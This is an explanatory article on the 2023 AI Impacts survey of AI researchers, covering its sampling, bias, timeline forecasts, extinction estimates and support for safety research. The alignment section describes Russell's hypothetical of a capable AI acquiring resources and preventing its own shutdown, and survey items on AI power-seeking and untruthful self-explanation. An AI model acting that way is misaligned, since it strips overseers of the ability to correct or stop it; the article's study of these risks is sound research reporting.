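# The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI: what researchers feared, how much safety work they wanted and how fast they wanted AI to go

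## How the survey was run and who answered

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a recurring questionnaire that asks people who publish AI research what they expect from the technology and how worried they are about it. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, runs it. Katja Grace, who has led every round, started it with outside collaborators in 2016 and repeated it in 2022 and 2023 with almost the same questions. In 2023, 2,778 researchers answered, up from 738 a year earlier, which made it the largest survey of AI researchers so far, as far as AI Impacts could tell. Grace, Stewart and colleagues reported the results in a January 2024 preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published a revised paper under the same title in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025.

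The survey went out in October 2023, almost a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter asking labs to pause the training of their largest models. In May, the Center for AI Safety had released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The EU was negotiating its AI Act, and Britain was about to host a summit on AI safety. The previous round of the survey closed in August 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so the two rounds allow a rough before-and-after comparison.

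### From 21,800 names to 2,778 answers

AI Impacts tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at one of six venues. Five are conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI), where machine learning researchers publish most of their work, and the sixth is the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR). Earlier rounds had drawn only on NeurIPS and ICML, and the 2022 round only on a random half of those conferences' authors, because a different survey was using the other half. The 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held much the same views as the full sample, which suggests that widening the pool did not spoil comparisons between years.

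The team gathered about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Of those, 1,607 bounced, leaving 18,459 that worked.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a test, run before the main mailing, of whether payment would raise the response rate. The team drew two random groups of 1,003 addresses and offered payment to only one. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so from 15 October the team extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group. Participants were offered $50, or the same amount to charity, for a questionnaire that took an estimated 16 minutes. The team then sent at least four reminders. By the close on 24 October, 2,778 people, or 15% of the working addresses, had answered at least one question, and 95% of those people finished the questionnaire.

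The 15% response rate is fairly normal for this sort of survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods cites a 2003 analysis of 199 online surveys, in which the median response rate was 26% but surveys with more than 20,000 invitations could expect something like 10%. A similarly large survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues in 2025 had a 4% response rate. A normal response rate could still bias the results if the people who answered differ from those who didn't.

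### Two kinds of error

To keep the survey short, AI Impacts randomly assigned each person one of many paths through the questionnaire, so hardly anyone saw all of it. Most questions went to between 5% and 50% of respondents. On some topics, AI Impacts also gave random groups different wordings to test how much the wording affected the answers. Sample sizes therefore vary by result, and almost all are smaller than the full 2,778 respondents.

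| Question | Answers | 95% margin for a result near 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run impact of advanced AI | 2,704 | ±1.9 points |
| Concern about eleven risk scenarios | 1,345 | ±2.7 |
| Priority of AI safety research | 1,329 | ±2.7 |
| Importance of the alignment problem | 1,322 | ±2.7 |
| Chance of an extinction-level outcome, most-asked wording | 1,321 | ±2.7 |
| Preferred pace of AI progress | 675 | ±3.8 |

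The last column shows sampling error, which is due to chance in who was asked each question. It equals 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of people who answered. With about 1,300 answers, it is a little under 3 percentage points, small enough to ignore for most purposes.

Participation bias is a different problem, and more answers don't shrink it. It arises when the people who reply differ in opinion from the people who don't. Take the finding that 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. The share among everyone invited is

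0.15 × 70% + 0.85 × q,

where q is the share among the 85% who never replied. Nobody knows q. If it were zero, the true figure would be 10.5%. If it were 100%, the true figure would be 95.5%. So in the worst case a result with a margin under 3 points is compatible with nearly anything.

Neither extreme is plausible. For support to fall below half of everyone invited, it would have to be under about 46% among the people who didn't answer, about 24 points lower than among those who did. That would be a big gap given that the invitation didn't mention safety, but not an absurd one. The criticism that worried researchers answered more often, and so inflated the extinction figures, also assumes that the people who didn't answer differ from those who did.

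### What the authors know about the people who didn't reply

The most direct evidence on who answered comes from comparing random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. The team used public information to find each person's gender, region, PhD start year, citations and employer. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the base rate, and people in Asia at 84%. Grace and colleagues write in the journal abstract that most groups responded "at similar rates", which understates the shortfall in industry staff.

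The shortfall matters if those groups think differently, but mostly they don't seem to. Respondents in industry and academia gave the same median chance of an extremely bad outcome. Women expected less extreme results in both directions, but they made up only around one in ten people in either group. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI about 11 years earlier than the rest, so adding more of them would have shortened the forecasts. The comparison covers only publicly available information, such as citation counts, so it would miss differences in views about AI risk between people who look the same on those measures.

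The organizers tried to keep people's views from influencing whether they answered. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress", but it also linked to earlier rounds and included the organizers' names and affiliations, so recipients could have worked out more. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 left without answering anything. AI Impacts points out that these people could have seen at most the first three pages, and only the third mentions extinction.

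The paper also argues that few respondents were enthusiasts, since only 10.3% said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. That is less reassuring than it looks, because the next answer down was "a lot", which the questionnaire illustrated with having thought enough to have one's own views. An appendix table counts 1,113 people in those two categories together, around 40% of everyone who took part. In the same table, 71% of this group gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, which is inconsistent with the next table, where what looks like the same group has a median of 5% on the same question.

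A cleaner test is to look at respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought, since they probably didn't spend a quarter of an hour on the survey out of enthusiasm for it. Their median estimate of the chance of an extinction-level outcome was 5%, the same as for the whole sample.

The remaining concern is people who decline because they dislike the whole subject, and there is little evidence about them. In its 2024 round, AI Impacts added a link where people could say why they were declining. Of the tens of thousands invited, twelve used it, and two of those said that one of their motives was to prevent consequences they expected from such research. Bias could also run the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), an outside review, warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what the field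 can achieve. Overall, a massive distortion looks unlikely but a moderate one is hard to rule out, so a five-point gap between two answers deserves much less trust than a forty-point gap.

### What they forecast, and how far to trust the dates

Many of the risk questions asked respondents to imagine "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which the survey defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, don't count, and the machines only have to be feasible, not in use. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities; the team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. Assuming science continues without major disruption, the combined forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, thirteen years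 sooner than in the 2022 round. A separate group answered about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their 50% date was 2116. The two ideas are nearly the same, yet the dates are 69 years apart, and the team says it doesn't know why. For HLMI alone, the 50% date was 17 years away when people named a year for a given probability, and 34 years away when they named a probability for a given year.

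Swings like that are one reason to doubt the dates, and the answers about single tasks are another. The survey asked about 39 narrower tasks, and around 250 people gave estimates for each. One task was to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems (seven questions, each carrying a million-dollar prize), "without more input from humans". In the preprint, Grace and colleagues report that respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do this within 27 years, or by about 2050. No other task was expected to take longer.

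The combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when machines outperform human workers at every task, was 2047. That is hard to reconcile with the forecast that an AI would solve one famous maths problem three years later.

The forecasts also change between rounds. The 50% date for HLMI shifted by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then moved thirteen years earlier in the next fourteen months. But of the 18 narrower tasks that were also in the 2016 survey, the 2023 respondents gave later dates for 15 than the 2016 respondents had. These comparisons test consistency and can't show how accurate any one date is, but they don't suggest that respondents know the timing well.

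"Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI", the paper reporting the survey, calls the answers educated guesses and notes that subject experts often predict badly. The probabilities given in response to the risk questions are a record of what researchers believed in October 2023, and much weaker evidence about what will happen. Answers about what society should do don't depend on forecasting skill in the same way, although the same beliefs surely influence them.

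### Money, two versions and a missing fourth round

The preprint lists one funder, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that also funds a good deal of research on AI risk. The journal version adds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supports work on existential risk, perhaps because that version covers the 2022 survey as well as the 2023 one. Readers may reasonably be wary of a survey about AI risk with these backers. AI Impacts replies that money for this kind of work is easy to find, so it has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the budget went to paying respondents in order to reduce bias. A better safeguard is probably that the team registered its analysis plan in advance and put the questions and anonymized answers online, so sceptics can check the questions for loaded wording.

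The headline percentages are the same in the preprint and the journal paper. The journal paper has nine authors, up from seven, and adds a comparison with other surveys. It also replaces the term "alignment problem" with "Russell's description of a key concern", after the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose argument the question summarized. The preprint states that all but four of the 39 tasks had at least even odds of being feasible within ten years, but then lists six exceptions. The journal paper corrects this to "all but six" but omits the list, so the 27-year figure for the maths problem appears only in the preprint.

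AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024, which Grace says used much the same method and questions. On 30 July 2025 she wrote that the results "should be out soon", replying to a forum post that asked for data more recent than 2023, AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025). The methods FAQ, posted that October, still listed them as "coming soon", and they don't appear to have come out since. Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 timeline forecasts in AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, with open-source code that the group plans to use on later rounds.

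## Which risks worried respondents, and how likely they thought extinction

AI Impacts asked 1,345 of the respondents how much concern each of eleven troubling AI scenarios deserves over the next thirty years. They could answer no concern, a little, substantial or extreme. For each scenario, at least a third chose substantial or extreme, according to AI Impacts' January 2024 summary.

| Order by "extreme" answers | Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
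|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| 2 | AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
| 3 | Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their people | 73% |
| 4 | AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |
| 5 | AI helps dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| 6 | Biased AI makes injustice worse, for example in hiring | 33–71% |
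| 7 | A powerful AI system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe | 33–71% |
| 8 | People spend time with AI instead of other people | 33–71% |
| 9 | Near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless | 47% |
| 10 | Powerful AI systems with the wrong goals reduce the human role in decisions | 33–71% |
| 11 | Near-full automation makes it hard to find meaning in life | 33–71% |

Grace and colleagues print percentages for six scenarios and show the other five only as bars in a chart, so those five rows have a range. In the preprint, they report that six scenarios worried more than half of respondents. Five of those are the ones above 70%, so only one of the rows with a range can have passed 50%.

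Two of the eleven scenarios describe the classic AI safety worry, a powerful system with the wrong goals. The one that ends in catastrophe came seventh, just below biased hiring, and the one in which people lose their say in decisions came tenth, ahead of only the worry about finding meaning without work.

The answers don't show that researchers thought rogue AI a minor issue. As the paper acknowledges, a scenario can deserve concern because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and the question didn't separate these. Someone who thinks deepfakes are certain to do moderate damage and that a rogue AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone could sensibly answer "substantial concern" to both. The question also covered only the next thirty years. That period ends in 2053, only six years after the combined forecast's 50% date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), so people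 who expected dangerous systems later than that had a reason to rate the wrong-goal scenarios lower.

The researchers were about as concerned about misinformation as the public. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 Harvard CAPS/Harris poll of US voters in which about 80% considered it an important concern, and a YouGov poll in which 85% worried about deepfakes. On jobs, 68% in the Harris poll and 50% in the YouGov poll were concerned, compared with 47% of the researchers. But Harris respondents were asked about mass unemployment and YouGov respondents about job replacement, while the researchers were asked about a much worse outcome, in which most people lose all economic power.

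### The long-run effect of human-level AI

Nearly everyone (2,704 people) answered a broader question about how good or bad the overall effect of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) on humanity will be in the long run, assuming HLMI exists at some point. Respondents divided 100% probability among five outcomes.

| Outcome | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, such as a fast rise in human flourishing | 23% | 10% |
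| Good on balance | 29% | 25% |
| Roughly neutral | 21% | 20% |
| Bad on balance | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 9% | 5% |

The medians add up to only 75% because each is the middle answer for its own row. The means add up to 100% and give a 52% chance of a good outcome of either kind and a 27% chance of a bad one.

Overall, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, while 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. In the whole sample, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, and one in ten respondents put it at 25% or more.

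The median probability respondents gave the worst outcome has been 5% in every round since 2016. The mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, the year of ChatGPT and the open letters about AI risk. Over the same period, the share of respondents who gave that outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%.

### Three ways of asking about extinction

AI Impacts also asked directly about extinction. Each respondent got one of three randomly chosen questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

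| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The means are so far above the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. (Grace and colleagues sometimes describe the last column as people who gave more than 10%. That can't be right, since with a median of exactly 10%, at most half of the answers can be higher.)

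All three questions cover humanity permanently losing control of its future as well as extinction. Someone who answered 5% might have meant a 1% chance that everyone dies and a 4% chance that humanity survives but permanently loses control. Headlines about a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity left out the loss of control.

In the middle row, the median probability for extinction caused by humans losing control of AI was twice the median for extinction caused by AI advances in any way. This is strange because the first event is one case of the second, so it can't be more likely.

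Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the two questions. Different people answered them, so some gap is normal, but the means differ by 3.2 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 1.2 points. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The 2022 survey had a gap in the same direction, with means of 20.5% and 15.7%.

The doubling of the median reflects a fairly small change in the answers. People like round numbers, so many answers fall on values such as 5% and 10%, and a small shift can move the median from one to the other. Here about four more people in every hundred answered 10% or above, which was enough to move it.

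The gap in the means still needs explaining. One explanation is the conjunction fallacy, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1983. People often judge a detailed story more likely than the broader event that contains it, because the detail makes it easier to picture. Losing control of a machine is a familiar story, and easier to picture than the vague "AI advances". Some respondents may also have misread the question as "if we can't control advanced AI, how likely is extinction?", which would justify a higher number. The answers are consistent with both explanations.

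The direct questions and the five-way split also gave oddly different results. An "extremely bad" outcome should be at least as likely as extinction or permanent disempowerment, which would surely count as one, but its mean was 9%, against 14% to 19% for the direct questions. Having to divide 100% among five outcomes probably lowered the figure, whereas a question about extinction alone involves no such trade-off. Some respondents may also have counted disempowerment as merely bad on balance.

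So the average changes by a factor of about two depending on the question's wording. The medians are steadier, at 5% in three of the four versions and 10% in the other. The typical answer can fairly be described as somewhere around 5 or 10%, but not more precisely than that.

### The complaint that the questions were alarmist

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collects several researchers' objections to the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He said many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some told respondents to assume HLMI will exist, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part because the survey asked about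 extinction without giving a mechanism. Others pointed to AI Impacts' funding from backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and counts AI among the main threats to humanity.

Dietterich is right that the five-way question assumes HLMI, but the three extinction questions don't, and they produced higher averages. The data also count against van Erven's objection, because the one question that named a mechanism produced the highest estimates. This does little to show that the estimates are accurate, but it does suggest that vagueness didn't inflate them.

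Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suspected that busy senior people ignore invitations to surveys like this one and leave juniors to answer. Senior researchers did reply less often, but those who replied mostly agreed with everyone else. An extremely bad outcome was at least 5% likely according to 58% of all respondents and 56% of those with more than 10,000 citations. The share was lower, at 48%, among people with twenty or more years in their field.

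Katja Grace replied in the article that it is worth knowing whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. She added that she had written a long piece on the counterarguments to AI-driven extinction. In its later FAQ, AI Impacts adds that half of respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation before the survey mentioned extinction. This answers the charge of obsession reasonably well, but it doesn't address Dietterich's other point, that most people filling in a survey aren't doing a careful risk analysis.

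### Would example odds have changed the answers?

The most worrying evidence about framing comes from a study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, who ran a forecasting tournament on existential risks and also questioned college graduates. According to Grace and colleagues, the graduates' estimates of the risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the question was asked. Their estimates were far lower when they first saw example odds of unlikely events. If AI researchers reacted in the same way, the survey's 5% would mean very little.

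Grace and colleagues accept that something similar might apply to their respondents, but doubt that it would be as strong, because researchers have quantitative training. Also, if practice in thinking about small risks lowered estimates, the people who had thought most about AI risk should have given the lowest numbers, but they gave higher ones.

In an appendix table, 71% of the 1,113 people who had thought most about the subject supposedly gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, but this figure clashes with the 5% median in the next table. Among the 621 who had thought little about the subject, the share was 34%.

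The table with the 71% and 34% figures is inconsistent with the published totals. 71% of 1,113 and 34% of 621 make about 1,000 people, and only about 1,020 in the whole sample gave 10% or more. That would leave about 20 of the roughly 970 respondents who had thought "a moderate amount", or 2%, which can't be right when the groups on either side are at 34% and 71%.

The most likely explanation is that two numbers were swapped in copying. In the same table, 41% of the people who had thought most gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely *good* outcome. If that 41% and the 71% are swapped back, and "more than 10%" means "10% or more", the medians in the next table become possible and the moderate group comes out at about 37%, between 34% and 41%. The anonymized answers are online, so readers can check this.

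The swap weakens the paper's argument but doesn't defeat it. People who had thought more were still slightly more likely to give 10% or above, at 41% against 34%. On the direct extinction questions their median was 9%, against 5% for those who had thought little. However, Grace and colleagues acknowledge that people may think about AI risk because it worries them, in which case the comparison doesn't show how practice affects estimates. Reading about AI risk also differs from seeing the odds of a freak accident just before answering. A proper test would show those odds to a random half of the researchers. Until someone does that, the 5% is good evidence that researchers don't dismiss the risk, but not a reliable estimate of its size.

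### What other surveys of experts found

Other surveys produced a spread of numbers, most of them lower. Grace and colleagues list several:

- In a 2019 survey of 524 machine learning researchers by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, the median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome from HLMI was 2%.
- In a 2022 survey of 327 researchers in computational linguistics, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.
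- In Karger's tournament, the median chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events.

The tournament question left out disempowerment and stopped at 2100, so its estimates should be lower. These differences may well explain the gap between 3% and 5%, but the gap between 5% and the superforecasters' 0.38% is much harder to explain this way. The superforecasters are also the group in this comparison with proven forecasting skill, although nobody has a track record on extinction.

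For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) analysed survey answers from 4,260 researchers, collected in June and July 2024. They asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and categorised the 3,718 replies. Only 3.4% mentioned existential risk, which seems at first to contradict AI Impacts' findings entirely. O'Donovan and colleagues call their result a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on speculative risks. They also argue that asking for probabilities, as AI Impacts did, hides how uncertain researchers are and how much their views vary.

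The two results are compatible because the questions were very different. Someone can put a 5% chance on extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. No single worry dominated the UCL replies. The most common was malicious use, at 10.6%, about three times the figure for existential risk. The coders counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately. Together with existential risk, these total at most 10.4%, since one reply could fall into several categories. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the coding, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about control or alignment.

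The UCL survey shows how much lower the percentages can be when a question is open. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*, an article about the same survey, reports that 77% of researchers chose misinformation and fake news from a list of possible harms. When they had to name their one greatest worry, 8.8% of replies were about misinformation. Similarly, the 3.4% for existential risk doesn't mean researchers are unconcerned about it, but it does show that extinction isn't what most of them worry about first. AI Impacts' own ranking of scenarios supports the same conclusion.

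Respondents' general attitudes were also similar across the surveys. In the UCL survey, 87% thought AI's benefits outweigh or match its risks. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues, in which the largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits. Similarly, 64% of AI Impacts respondents gave some probability to both the best and the worst outcome.

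### Do researchers think the public has misunderstood?

AI Impacts asked 671 respondents how far "people's concerns about future risks from AI" come from misunderstandings of AI research. Of these, 11% answered "almost entirely" and 44% "to a large extent", while about 16% answered "not much" or "hardly at all". The 2022 answers were similar, with 59% choosing one of the top two categories, compared with 55% in 2023.

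This is compatible with a median 5% chance of something like extinction, despite the apparent tension, because the question didn't specify which people or which concerns. A researcher could think that the public fears conscious robots for silly reasons and also that advanced AI might end badly for other reasons. The UCL replies hint at the same irritation. In that survey, 5.4% named the public's poor understanding of AI as their greatest worry and 5.1% named hype, both ahead of existential risk.

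## How hard respondents judged alignment and how much safety research they wanted

About 1,320 people read and judged an argument for why advanced AI might be dangerous. Stuart Russell set out the argument on the website Edge in 2014, and AI Impacts quoted it at length in the questionnaire. The extinction questions, in another part of the survey, gave respondents no such argument.

Russell worries that machines will become very good at making decisions, not that they will become conscious. A good decision in this sense is one that scores well on a "utility function", a formula for how desirable each outcome is. That formula may not match what people value, because human values are very hard to write down. Russell also claims that any sufficiently capable system will try to keep itself running and to acquire resources and computing power, because these help with whatever task it has been given.

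He backs this up with a point from mathematics. When a system controls n variables but its goal depends on only k of them, it will often push the rest to extreme values, which is bad if people care about one of those.

Russell describes the problem as getting "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". For example, a hospital might ask an AI system to divide 100 nurses between the emergency department and the wards so that emergency patients wait as little as possible. If every extra emergency nurse shortens the wait a little, the best solution puts all 100 in the emergency department and leaves none on the wards. The system hasn't malfunctioned, because the goal didn't include the wards.

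A manager would notice the empty wards and switch the system off. A system that is switched off can't shorten anyone's wait, so a capable enough system would have a reason to prevent the shutdown.

### What respondents made of it

Most respondents thought Russell's argument "points at an important problem". Of those asked, 41% called the problem very important and 13% put it among the most important in the field. Another 32% called it moderately important, 9% said it was not important and 5% said it wasn't a real problem.

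Most respondents thought alignment was harder than other problems in AI, with 36% rating it harder and 21% much harder. Only 13% thought it was easier. But when AI Impacts asked how valuable it is to work on alignment today, compared with other problems in AI, the answers were almost evenly balanced: 31% said more valuable, 39% as valuable and 30% less valuable.

The importance figures may slightly overstate agreement with Russell. Respondents read his argument without a counterargument, and three of the five possible answers began with "yes". AI Impacts tried several wordings of the extinction question but only one wording of this question, so nobody knows how much a more neutral version would change the result.

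The 2022 comparison figures below come from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), and the 2016 figures come from the blog Slate Star Codex.

| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very important, or among the most important in the field | 39% | 58% | 54% |
| Harder or much harder than other AI problems | chart only | 57% | 57% |
| More or much more valuable to work on today | 8% | 27% | 31% |
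| Less or much less valuable to work on today | 63% | 40% | 30% |

Grace and colleagues show the 2016 difficulty ratings only in a chart, but they say respondents have since come to see the alignment problem as harder, more important and more urgent.

Most of the change in importance ratings came before 2022. The share of respondents who put Russell's problem among the most important in the field fell from 21% in 2022 to 13% in 2023. If about as many people answered this question in 2022 as answered the one on safety research (263), a drop that large would rarely happen by chance. Researchers therefore didn't rate the problem more highly after ChatGPT and the open letters, although fewer of them thought other work was more valuable.

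### Why important didn't mean more valuable

In 2023, 54% of respondents rated the alignment problem very important or higher, but only 31% thought working on it was more valuable than working on other AI problems. Scott Alexander of Slate Star Codex saw a starker contrast in the 2016 results and was surprised that so few researchers put the risk of a hostile AI near the top of the list.

Some of the apparent gap probably comes from the two questions' different scales. Someone who thinks alignment is very important, but thinks the same of five other problems, would naturally answer "as valuable". On importance, only the top answer compares the problem with the rest of the field, and 13% chose it. On value, 9% chose "much more valuable" and 22% "more valuable". If anything, respondents rated the problem slightly higher when they had to compare it with others.

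Distant timelines could explain some of the rest. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047, so a respondent might think the problem serious but not yet pressing. Many also expected a long gap between HLMI and machines vastly better than humans at every profession. The median respondent gave such machines a 10% chance of arriving within two years of HLMI and a 60% chance within thirty.

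But something other than timelines must have caused much of the drop between 2016 and 2022 in the share who thought the work less valuable. That share fell by 23 points while the HLMI date moved only one year earlier (though HLMI was about seven years closer, because time had passed). Between 2022 and 2023, the date moved thirteen years earlier and the share fell by 10 points, which is consistent with timelines being the main reason.

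Another possible explanation is that respondents doubted anyone could make progress on the problem, which would leave little value in working on it. But a harder problem isn't necessarily hopeless, and its difficulty may be a reason to start early. The trend since 2016 is also evidence against this explanation. Respondents have come to see the problem as both harder and more valuable to work on, whereas one would expect the value ratings to fall if difficulty put them off.

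These comparisons are fairly weak evidence because they involve different people in different years. A better test would check whether the respondents who expected HLMI soonest also thought the work most valuable, and whether those who found the problem hardest thought it least valuable. Grace and colleagues don't report either result, but anyone can check for these patterns in the anonymized answers where the same person answered both questions.

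Even that wouldn't show the effect of the word "today". It may have led respondents to consider whether the work could wait, but they all got the same wording, so AI Impacts would have to remove the word for a random half of them to find out. For now, the different scales are the best-supported explanation. Timelines may well contribute, and the data give little support to tractability as an explanation.

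### What they expected AI systems to be like

Respondents seem to have found one half of Russell's argument more convincing than the other. AI Impacts asked roughly 650 of them to rate, for each of eleven traits, how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have it.

Grace and colleagues report that 82% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that some AI systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. They also report that 81% expected systems that can talk like a human expert on most topics, and 69% expected systems that often surprise people.

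Respondents considered "take actions to attain power" the least likely of the eleven traits, and it was the only one with a median answer below an even chance. This is roughly Russell's claim about resources and self-preservation. Grace and colleagues call it arguably the most sinister trait on the list, because a prominent argument for extinction risk depends on it.

The low ranking is striking because a single power-seeking system would have been enough for a "yes". But a respondent could accept Russell's claim, which covers only sufficiently capable systems, and still doubt that such systems will exist by 2043, four years before the forecast's 50% date for HLMI. Respondents were also far from a consensus, as no more than 55% chose "very likely" or "very unlikely" for any trait.

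AI Impacts also asked 912 people whether users of typical state-of-the-art AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. "True reasons" meant that the AI correctly explains its internal decision-making in a way humans can understand, whether or not the decision itself is right.

Most respondents doubted it: 26% said very unlikely (under 10%) and 35% unlikely (10–40%), for a total of 61%. Only 20% thought it likely or very likely. (AI Impacts' results page gives 5% for "very unlikely", but then the answers add up to only 80%, so the journal's 26% must be the correct figure.)

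Respondents were a little more hopeful about 2043, when the median respondent saw an even chance that people would be able to trust at least some AI systems to explain their actions accurately. The greater optimism may not reflect faith in progress, because the 2028 question was about typical advanced systems, which is a much harder standard to meet.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has since studied the related problem of overseeing AI systems. Its paper *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on 25 expert interviews and describes how people oversee these systems today and how that oversight could get worse.

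That report is about whether overseers can audit and monitor a model, which isn't quite the same as whether a user can get a true explanation from it. 2028 is still more than a year away, so it's too early to say whether the doubters were right.

### How much safety research they wanted

The most quoted result on safety is that 70% of 1,329 respondents thought society should prioritize AI safety research more than it "currently" does. It comes from a different question, to which 36% answered "more" and 34% "much more", while 8% wanted less priority.

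AI Impacts defined AI safety research very broadly, as any AI-related research that aims mainly to minimize the risks of AI systems and not to improve their capabilities. It gave four examples:

- making machine learning easier for humans to interpret, for the sake of safety
- research on long-term existential risks
- formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification
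- policy research on how to maximize the public benefits of AI

The last of these barely fits the definition, because maximizing benefits isn't the same as reducing risks. Someone who cares only about spreading the gains from AI could reasonably have answered "more".

In 2023, a random half of respondents saw a fifth example of safety research, about finding and reducing bias in AI models. The example made no detectable difference to support for safety research, though it might have been expected to attract people who worry about discrimination and not about extinction. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 56% of the time (p = 0.564), and the samples were big enough to rule out an average shift of more than about a seventh of one step on the five-point scale. This doesn't show which risks respondents had in mind, because the definition was broad enough to cover bias even without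 the example.

Support used to be much lower.

| How much society should prioritize safety research | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much less | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| Less | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| About the same | 38% | 20% | 22% |
| More | 35% | 35% | 36% |
| Much more | 14% | 33% | 34% |
| **More or much more** | **49%** | **68%** | **70%** |
| Number of answers | 167 | 263 | 1,329 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the share of respondents who wanted "about the same" amount of safety research fell 18 points, and the share who wanted "much more" rose 19. The other shares barely changed, with "more" staying at 35%.

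The early samples are small, so it's worth checking whether chance could explain the rise. The standard error of the difference between two percentages is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

The standard error of the difference between 2016 and 2022 is √(0.49 × 0.51/167 + 0.68 × 0.32/263), or about 4.8 points. The rise was 19 points, nearly four times the standard error, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 tries. Between 2022 and 2023 the rise was only 2 points, well within sampling error, since the standard error is about 3.1 points.

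Most researchers surveyed in 2022 already wanted more safety research, and that round closed before ChatGPT's release. The chatbot boom that followed may have raised the share further, since the figures are compatible with anything from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 8 between 2022 and 2023, but it can't have caused the big earlier shift.

It's harder to say when in those six years the shift happened. Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a survey in 2019, but they changed many of the questions, and AI Impacts considers much of their data not directly comparable. Individual researchers may not have changed their minds, because the field had many newcomers by 2022 who may have arrived with different views. To compare the same researchers over time, AI Impacts did recontact people who had answered the earlier surveys, but the 49% and 68% come from the general samples.

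The two groups also had different baselines, since "currently" meant 2016 for one and 2022 for the other, and the amount of safety research almost certainly grew in between. If researchers' ideal amount had stayed the same, fewer of them would likely have asked for more. Many more did, so their ideal amount probably grew faster than the research.

### What "more" leaves open

The question didn't measure how much more safety research respondents wanted. Someone who wanted a 10% increase and someone who wanted ten times as much could both have answered "more", and AI Impacts didn't tell respondents how much research was already being done. A third of respondents chose "much more", which suggests they wanted more than a token increase.

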